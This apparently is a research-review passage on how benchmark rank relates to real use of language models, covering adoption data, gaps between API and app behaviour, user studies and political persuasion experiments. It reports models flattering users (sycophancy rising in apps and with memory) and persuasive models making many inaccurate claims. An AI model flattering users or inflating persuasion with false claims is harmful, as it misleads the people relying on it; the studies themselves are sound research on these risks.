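In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, a period that included three major releases: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of all three rose quickly, then levelled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly even though Google had not been known for leading models. This is evidence that capability attracts users, at least those who build software.

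Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and cost $1.25 per million tokens to Claude's $3. But Claude still processed more tokens. The comparison is not entirely fair to Gemini, because Google was limiting how much developers could use the early version and Fradkin had less than three weeks of data after its release. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss (he mentions "vibes"), a stronger brand or better integration with coding tools.

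The releases also differed in where their users came from. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of the previous Claude Sonnet fell sharply, but use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an obvious drop for any competitor. This suggests that developers don't just move to whichever model ranks highest, since each release would then have taken users from rival companies. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes the same pattern for the later Claude Opus 4.5, which took few users from Gemini.

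In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) extended the work to December 2025 and matched each model's usage to its score on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Newer and higher-scoring models clearly gained share. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of tokens, and none had existed in February. Over the year, the token-weighted median score rose from 30 to 44 out of 100.

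Even so, about nine-tenths of tokens went to models that scored roughly 60 or less, although the best model available in December scored over 70. The average score of the models used was 51 for programming, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Score alone accounted for only about 10% of the variation in (log) price, and models with nearly the same score could differ in price a hundredfold.

Scientists also move quickly to new models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting a model as adopted only if researchers had used it to produce results. With each later release year, models reached their peak use 27% sooner and spent 23% less time above half of that peak. Larger models had more adopters, and there was weaker evidence that models available through a commercial interface did too. But a model's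 release year predicted how long it stayed in use much better than its size or openness did.

It is hard to tell how much of the rapid uptake of new models is due to capability. New models usually score higher, as Zhu found, but they also get publicity, and their developers encourage customers to move to them. Rapid uptake could therefore produce a correlation between rank and adoption even if nobody looked at the ranks.

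### Price, role-play and reasons to stay

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter and others for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they stand to gain from a lively market with many models, but their data are unusually detailed.

Price explained little of the difference in use between models. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 10%, but they compared companies selling access to the same model. The two results are consistent if developers readily switch to a cheaper seller but are slow to give up a model that suits them.

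Very cheap models had few users if they were also weak. Qwen 2 7B, a small model from Alibaba, cost about five cents per million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly two dollars, yet Claude handled about 9,000 times as many tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the low use of such models to weak performance, poor visibility or a lack of integrations. The data cannot separate these causes, but performance probably explains some of a gap that large. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 15 cents and was nearly as widely used as Claude without leading the benchmarks, so a model apparently needs to be good enough for the job but not the best.

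Whether a model is good enough depends on the job. Role-play, in which the model acts as a character in a game, story or personal fantasy, made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open models, which anybody can download and run. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models suit role-play because they often have lighter content filters and developers can adapt them. Users want a consistent character and some emotional nuance, which the Artificial Analysis index does not test. Demirer and colleagues found that people used models with considerably lower scores for role-play than for programming.

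These preferences matter for influence because hours of conversation with a fictional companion seem more likely to affect someone's feelings than a request to fix code. On OpenRouter, people use the highest-scoring models disproportionately for coding and lower-scoring ones disproportionately for companionship. A ranking by total tokens would hide this difference, since programming accounted for more than half of all tokens by late 2025.

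A model can attract users without keeping them. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, then checked how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. The researchers suggest that each model was the first to solve some problem these users had, and that the users then built their systems around it. If so, a model gains loyal users when it is the first to offer a capability they need, and some of them stay after other models catch up. Early starters may also be more committed users, which would produce the same pattern.

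Several groups of DeepSeek users left and came back, presumably after trying alternatives. People may stay with a consumer app for reasons that hardly apply to developers, including saved conversations and, for some, attachment to the chatbot.

### What downloads of open models add

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) may offer the best evidence that rank affects adoption. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open models, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024, both on the Artificial Analysis index and in Arena, where people compare anonymous answers. The lead in performance was modest, but cumulative downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while those of American models rose from 177 million to 723 million. Lambert and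 Brand argue that people who want an open model tend to pick the best one, so a small advantage in quality can lead to much wider use.

Their argument is plausible for the largest models, but models with under 10 billion parameters, which are far from the top of any leaderboard, account for about three-quarters of downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family leads largely because it includes many small models that are cheap to run. In February 2026, six of these small models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other leading developers combined. These figures overstate how many people use small models, because automated software tests download them repeatedly.

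To compare models of similar size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by a benchmark for its size class:

**relative adoption = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)**

Here *D* is the number of downloads of model *m* in the first *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in size class *b*. A score above 1 means a model is among the ten most downloaded of its size at that age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 in the months after its release, although by May 2026 it had the fourth-highest total downloads in its class. OpenAI's name probably helped GPT-OSS, but other features of the model may have contributed too.

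Meta's Llama models lost usage on OpenRouter in 2025 but were still widely downloaded and adapted. In January, they handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's count, which included only each month's top ten models. Their share fell sharply after the release of Llama 4 in April, and by August no Llama model was in the top ten. Yet Llama remained second in total downloads, and about a tenth of new adapted models on Hugging Face still used it as their base. Developers who have built something on a model have more reason to keep it than those who pay by the token, who can switch quickly.

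### Defaults, bundling and ChatGPT's head start

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they choose which model to use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that the data exclude developers' own consumer apps. If a model's rank is only loosely related to its use among these buyers, the relationship is probably even weaker among people who have never seen a leaderboard.

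Most people adopt an app, and the company behind it decides which model they talk to. Companies usually change the default when they release a new model, so the model may change even for someone who never opens the settings menu. A more capable model can therefore reach a huge number of people almost immediately, without any of them judging it better. The default also may not be the version at the top of the leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place at its costly maximum setting, which no company is likely to offer to everyone for free.

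When a chatbot is bundled with software people already use, they don't have to choose an app. Microsoft put Copilot into programs that office workers already used, Google puts Gemini on Android phones, and Meta has an assistant inside WhatsApp. In Davis's terms, this makes a chatbot easier to use without making it more capable, and it may become a habit. Free access can have a similar effect. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people used xAI's models mostly for programming until late 2025, when some consumer apps began offering them for free and their use spread to role-play and academic questions. They think the offer brought in many people who were not developers.

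The launch of ChatGPT comes close to a natural experiment. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, using a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Developers had been able to pay for closely related models for months, but those models had drawn little public attention. ChatGPT added post-training for conversation and a simple web page that anyone could use for free, and a million people signed up within five days. The post-training made the model more useful, so capability in the broad sense was not quite constant. But adoption grew far more than the underlying model's knowledge or reasoning ability.

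Capability probably helped ChatGPT keep growing. According to Demirer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 each led the Artificial Analysis index for about a year, so early users who looked for alternatives would not have found anything better. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro briefly took the lead, before OpenAI regained it with a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. ChatGPT kept its audience in the meantime. Santini and colleagues cite an August 2024 Reuters report that ChatGPT had passed 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the year before.

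The top-ranked model now changes even faster. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index in late October 2026 and was fourth by the middle of November. An audience the size of ChatGPT's is unlikely to change much in three weeks, so a ranking of chatbots by number of users could match the capability ranking one month and not the next, even if few people switched apps.

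## How the product and the user change what a model does

One question in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, asks which of four numbers (458, 463, 547 and 559) does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. Testers usually send such questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with a model directly. The model receives the question and all four options, with no earlier conversation, and gets credit for choosing 559.

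A parent checking homework will probably use an app. The app puts a system prompt, instructions that users don't normally see, before the parent's message. It may also add notes from earlier chats, set how long the model reasons and let the model search the web. The parent may leave out a number from the problem or ask a follow-up question. Any of these can change the model's answer.

### The same prompt through an API and an app

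Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the ordinary web page. They tested seven systems between March and May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 Thinking. Six of their nine benchmarks covered general ability, and the other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They ran each prompt five times through both the API and the web page, submitting to the two within seconds of each other, and switched off memory and, where they could, web search.

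All seven systems did worse on average in the app than through the API. The overall gap was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). GPT 5.4 Thinking lost the most (4.6 points) and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking the least (1.9). There were exceptions on single benchmarks, such as GPT 5.3 Instant scoring higher in the app on BBQ, the bias benchmark. App answers were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the app, compared with 96.9% through the API.

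Sycophancy showed the largest gap. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a rewritten version that reverses the moral position, so a model that sides with the writer both times is probably just being agreeable. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model sided with the writer both times.

| System | Through the API | In the app |
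|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| Average | 20.9% | 32.8% |

Without this test, the average gap across the benchmarks would be about 2.4 points. So API testing was least accurate about the behaviour that matters most for social influence, and it mostly understated how sycophantic the products were.

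The order also changed, with GPT 5.3 Instant the most sycophantic of the seven through the API but the third least sycophantic in the app. The two rankings in the table correlate at only 0.5, close to the average of 0.52 for all nine benchmarks. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored within a few points of the others, and 0.96 on the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. This is another example of the narrow-range problem, in which small differences between leading models don't hold when the setting changes.

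Oddly, the systems' API scores on AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge, correlate more strongly with their app ranking for sycophancy (a rank correlation of 0.75) than their API sycophancy scores do. Systems with higher knowledge scores tended to be less sycophantic. This could easily be chance, because there are only seven systems from three companies, and the correlation for MMLU is only 0.43. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that capability is irrelevant.

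The hidden system prompt was an obvious possible cause of the difference between the app and the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of these prompts to their API requests. For the five systems with such prompts, the average gap in accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, although consistency fell to nearly the level of the app. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning made very little. The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Companies may also serve slightly different models under the same name, which outsiders can't check. The audit therefore shows that an API score is an unreliable substitute for a test of the product, but it doesn't show which part of the product is responsible.

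### What memory adds

Many apps also carry information from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software extracts short notes from a chat, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a later chat, and adds them to the model's input. The rounding question might then reach the model along with a note that the user teaches seven-year-olds.

Ho and Koyejo, who also worked on the API audit, had earlier studied real accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), they asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Only four were benchmark questions, two from MMLU and two from a test of moral judgement, and the researchers chose them because the models' answers to them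 already varied.

Replies from real accounts were more varied than replies through the API on all nine recommendation prompts. When asked to list some companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in people's accounts. For Patagonia, the rates were 91% and 37%. Someone testing only the API would have greatly overestimated how often the chatbots recommend the same two companies to different users. Answers to the MMLU questions also varied more in real accounts, and for one question they included all four options.

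Personalisation probably explains part of this, but any other difference between an app and an API could also contribute. Half of the people who started the survey dropped out, and in four of the 32 chats checked through working links, the participant had not opened a new conversation as instructed.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, each with a different chat history or profile, because two questions can't give a benchmark score. The same model's score varied by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated first from fifth place on a public leaderboard. This result comes from the simulated users, not the 800 real ones, so it depends on how realistic the simulated users were.

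Memory can also make a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice on disputes from the same Reddit forum, with and without context from these conversations. When the models received a summary of the user, agreement sycophancy (overly agreeable or flattering advice) rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the summary but became 25% more sycophantic when it received the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change with either, so memory does not always have this effect.

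Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics. The explanations leaned towards a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess about their views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%, although Claude generally scores higher on benchmarks. These results do not show whether such tailoring makes a model more persuasive.

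### What happens when people ask the question themselves

In the studies so far, the researchers wrote the final question, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) let users write it. Its 650 participants were given MMLU questions, including the one about rounding, and talked to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b before answering. They earned ten cents for each right answer. They could not copy and paste the question, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a problem in mind rather than on a page. The models also answered all 396 questions alone, 50 times each.

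The table shows the percentage of right answers, with users who could turn to the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with users | Llama alone | Llama with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

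GPT-4o's average lead fell from 25 points to 9, and to 5 when users had tried the question themselves first. It still led in every row, so the benchmark correctly predicted which model would help people more but greatly overstated the difference. These two models are far apart, and between two leading models, a lead that shrank this much might be too small to notice.

Llama's recovery was largely due to its users. On the moral scenarios, people in the Llama group got 79% right without help, so they presumably ignored much of its output.

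Chang and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations. In only 34% did the user restate the question almost exactly and submit the model's answer, as a benchmark assumes. When users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. A common cause was that the user asked a related but ambiguous question. For example, if a parent types "which number doesn't round to 500?" without the four options, the model can't identify the intended answer.

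Even so, the chatbots helped much more than they hurt. Among people who had already tried a question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after a conversation, while 10% of right answers became wrong.

### Later turns

Most benchmark questions test a single answer, but a conversation may go on for hours. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half in the app. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. This is cheaper than recruiting such people, but the simulated user may not behave as a real one would. Two research assistants rated every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

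In the app, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall. ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 started at a low rate and peaked near the end. The two models would therefore have responded very differently to a user who became more convinced of a delusion as the hours passed, and an average score would not show this difference.

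Whether the API or the app was worse depended on the model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. Results also changed over time. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these prompts. By October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two raters agreed only moderately, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large reversal.

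### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read short descriptions of an illness and imagined it was theirs. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group provided 600 responses.

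When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

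The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because users had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 randomly sampled conversations, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The rest was lost when users failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users' final lists were barely more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

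Small differences in wording could also change the advice people received. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

The models' ranking depended on what was measured. When tested without users, Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions, but in conversation it mentioned a relevant one most often. Its users still named the fewest. The margins of error overlap, so none of these rankings is certain, but the test without users would have been little help in choosing between the models. Scores on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, were no more useful. On its questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded, and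 the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. People with training seem to benefit more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students presumably know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously. Even professionals can fail to use all of a model's ability. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, but clinicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform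 the AI alone.

### From accuracy to influence

When a participant in the Oxford study ignored a correct suggestion, the model had failed to influence them, at least about an imaginary illness. But none of these studies measured whether people changed opinions they already held or felt differently afterwards. They also don't show that persuasion transfers as badly as accuracy. A user who leaves out a symptom can ruin a diagnosis, but a chatbot arguing for lower taxes needs very little information from the user.

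The studies show that even performance on the benchmark's own kind of task carries over imperfectly to the product and its users, which alone weakens any forecast of influence. Suppose app scores correlate with influence at 0.6, the figure assumed earlier. If API scores correlate with app scores at 0.52, as in the audit, and contain no other information about influence, they would correlate with influence at 0.52 × 0.6, or about 0.31.

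## Persuasion and its uneven link to capability

Persuasion is probably the easiest form of social influence to compare across models. Researchers can have several models argue for the same position, randomly assign people to the models, and measure how far their opinions move. Asking raters how persuasive a text looks would be cheaper, but Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match how much the text changes people's minds.

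Experiments so far suggest that capability helps a model persuade but does not reliably predict which leading model will persuade most.

### Size helps when post-training is the same

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and which of eight strategies to use, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

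The researchers measured model size by the computation used in pre-training, relying on outside estimates where developers keep the figure secret. Models trained with more computation generally score higher on benchmarks, but computation is not itself a benchmark score. Across all models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computation (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

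Hackenburg and colleagues gave some open models identical post-training, using 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these, the rise was 1.83 points per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85). The second interval includes zero but is too wide to rule out a useful effect of size. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

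The table shows the four models in the last of the three experiments.

| Model | Estimated computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |

Excluding the older GPT-4o, the smallest model was the most persuasive and the largest was the least persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain that much from size alone.

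Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training. OpenAI's methods are secret, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The update to GPT-4o may also have raised its benchmark scores. The gap is therefore good evidence that size doesn't determine persuasiveness among leading models, but weaker evidence that benchmark rank doesn't.

### Training, prompts and personal details

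Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without making them larger.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Reward modelling, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
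| Reward modelling, companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Reward modelling used a second model to choose the first model's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations was less useful. The gain was only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

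An earlier version of the article, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reports that reward modelling raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama itself did not change, so its score on a mathematics test would have stayed the same. However, a version of GPT-4o selected Llama's replies, so the combined system was considerably more capable than Llama alone.

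The most effective prompt was an instruction to give people facts and evidence. It had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that human campaigners regard well did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

Personalisation made little difference, despite widespread worry about tailored political messages. The models received each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age and party, but no version added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with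 the result in the table, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and so were better placed to detect a difference of 3 points.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. This follow-up covered only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether more capable models have longer-lasting effects.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful methods worked largely by adding information to the conversation. They used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasive effect at 0.77, though the interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among companies' own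 models.

This could explain why capability helps. A more knowledgeable model has more facts to draw on and can find relevant ones faster. But how many facts it uses depends heavily on its instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. With the information prompt, the share of this model's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Overall, the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its claims were about 13 percentage points less accurate. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier. But among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were reliably more accurate.

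The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model that tries to produce 25 facts in nine minutes probably runs out of accurate ones. Still, a benchmark that rewards factual accuracy could rank persuasive models low if it tested them while they were arguing a case.

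The researchers also used cross-validation to estimate the persuasive effect of combining the best model, prompt and training. The estimate was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### Comparing the newer leading models

These models are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later ones on 19,145 Americans in two experiments, in August and November 2025. Both covered in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. In the November experiment, the model always argued against the participant's existing view.

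The table gives the November results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An effect of 18.7 means that the share of people who took the model's side was 18.7 points higher than in the control group. These effects are not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured movement along a 100-point scale.

| Model | Overall | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
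| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) |

The overall standard errors are large partly because every model did much better on some topics than on others. Claude's effect was 31.4 points when it argued for the tuition policy but 7.1 when it argued against it. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4, so the difference is probably real.

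Grok also came last in all four combinations of topic and side. If the four models were equally persuasive, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of the same model coming last every time. The order of the others is less certain. On the original five-point opinion scale, Claude moved people by 0.576 points and GPT-5 by 0.563, which is practically a tie.

The August experiment tested an earlier generation of models, except for Grok 4, which was in both experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were in the middle on tuition. Grok 4 was just behind GPT-4.1 on that topic and slightly ahead of it on the minimum wage. Anthropic's models therefore led in two successive generations, which suggests that something about how a company trains its models carries over from one generation to the next. The experiments don't show whether what carries over is general ability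 or a way of talking.

### Why the information prompt stopped working

Chen, Kalla and Le used exactly the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues but found that it gave no overall advantage. In November, the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect by almost half.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier result comes from how Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinion. Their headline figures count only people who ended up on the model's side, so they miss anyone who moved from strong to mild disagreement. On their five-point scale, the information prompt was ahead for both topics in both experiments, by 0.003 to 0.062 points. These differences are small but point the same way as the earlier result.

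The rest seems to depend on the model. In August, the information prompt raised the effect on the five-point scale by about 16% for Claude, 24% for Gemini and 7% for Grok, but lowered it by 16% for GPT-4.1. The drop is odd because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had been at their most persuasive with the same prompt.

One possible explanation is that the prompt displaced a better approach that newer GPT models already had. When Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate the November conversations for ten strategies, GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to do something, such as call their representative. This strategy had the strongest association with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. But causation may run the other way, since a model might suggest calling a representative only once the user seems to be starting to agree.

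GPT-5 ranked first of the four models with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The two rankings put only two of the six pairs of models in the same order. No fixed capability ranking could match both, since benchmark scores don't change when a campaign rewrites the model's prompt.

### What a ranking of four models can prove

The capability results that Chen, Kalla and Le mention come from different tests, so they don't provide a capability ranking from the same month to compare with the overall persuasion order. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reputation as the best model for coding, while Grok 4 had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Grok's developer, xAI, reported that score, and Chen, Kalla and Le don't say which version of Grok 4 got it or whether that version could use tools.

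A model's version and settings can change where it ranks on capability. The effort setting alone makes a large difference to a model's score, so a score from one setting could give a model the wrong rank by a wide margin if the experiment ran it at another. A fair comparison would need scores for the exact versions and settings used in the experiment.

Release date is a much cruder measure of capability, but it is available for all four, and newer models tend to score higher.

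| Model | Released in 2025 | Rank by newness | Rank by persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | November | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | July | 4 | 4 |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

**ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))**

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The two rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs of models.

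This is very weak evidence of a link. Four models can appear in 24 different orders, and nine of those agree with the release dates on at least four pairs, so a result this good would happen by chance 37.5% of the time.

Even a perfect match with a proper benchmark would be weak evidence, since 1 in 24 random orderings would match by chance. Someone who tried five benchmarks with unrelated rankings would have a 19% chance of finding at least one perfect match. And because Claude and GPT-5 are nearly tied, repeating the experiment could easily swap their order and break the match.

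Combining studies would help, but there are few to combine. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders, which had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive. Differences between model families were not significant (*p* = 0.596), but there were only five estimates for GPT-3 models, four for GPT-4 models and three for Claude.

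With so few estimates, the analysis could have missed a sizeable difference. The interval for Claude compared with GPT-4 ran from 0.30 standard deviations worse to 0.10 better. The human comparisons also differed. Claude was compared with campaign advertisements and people paid to persuade, while some of the GPT-3 studies used short written messages.

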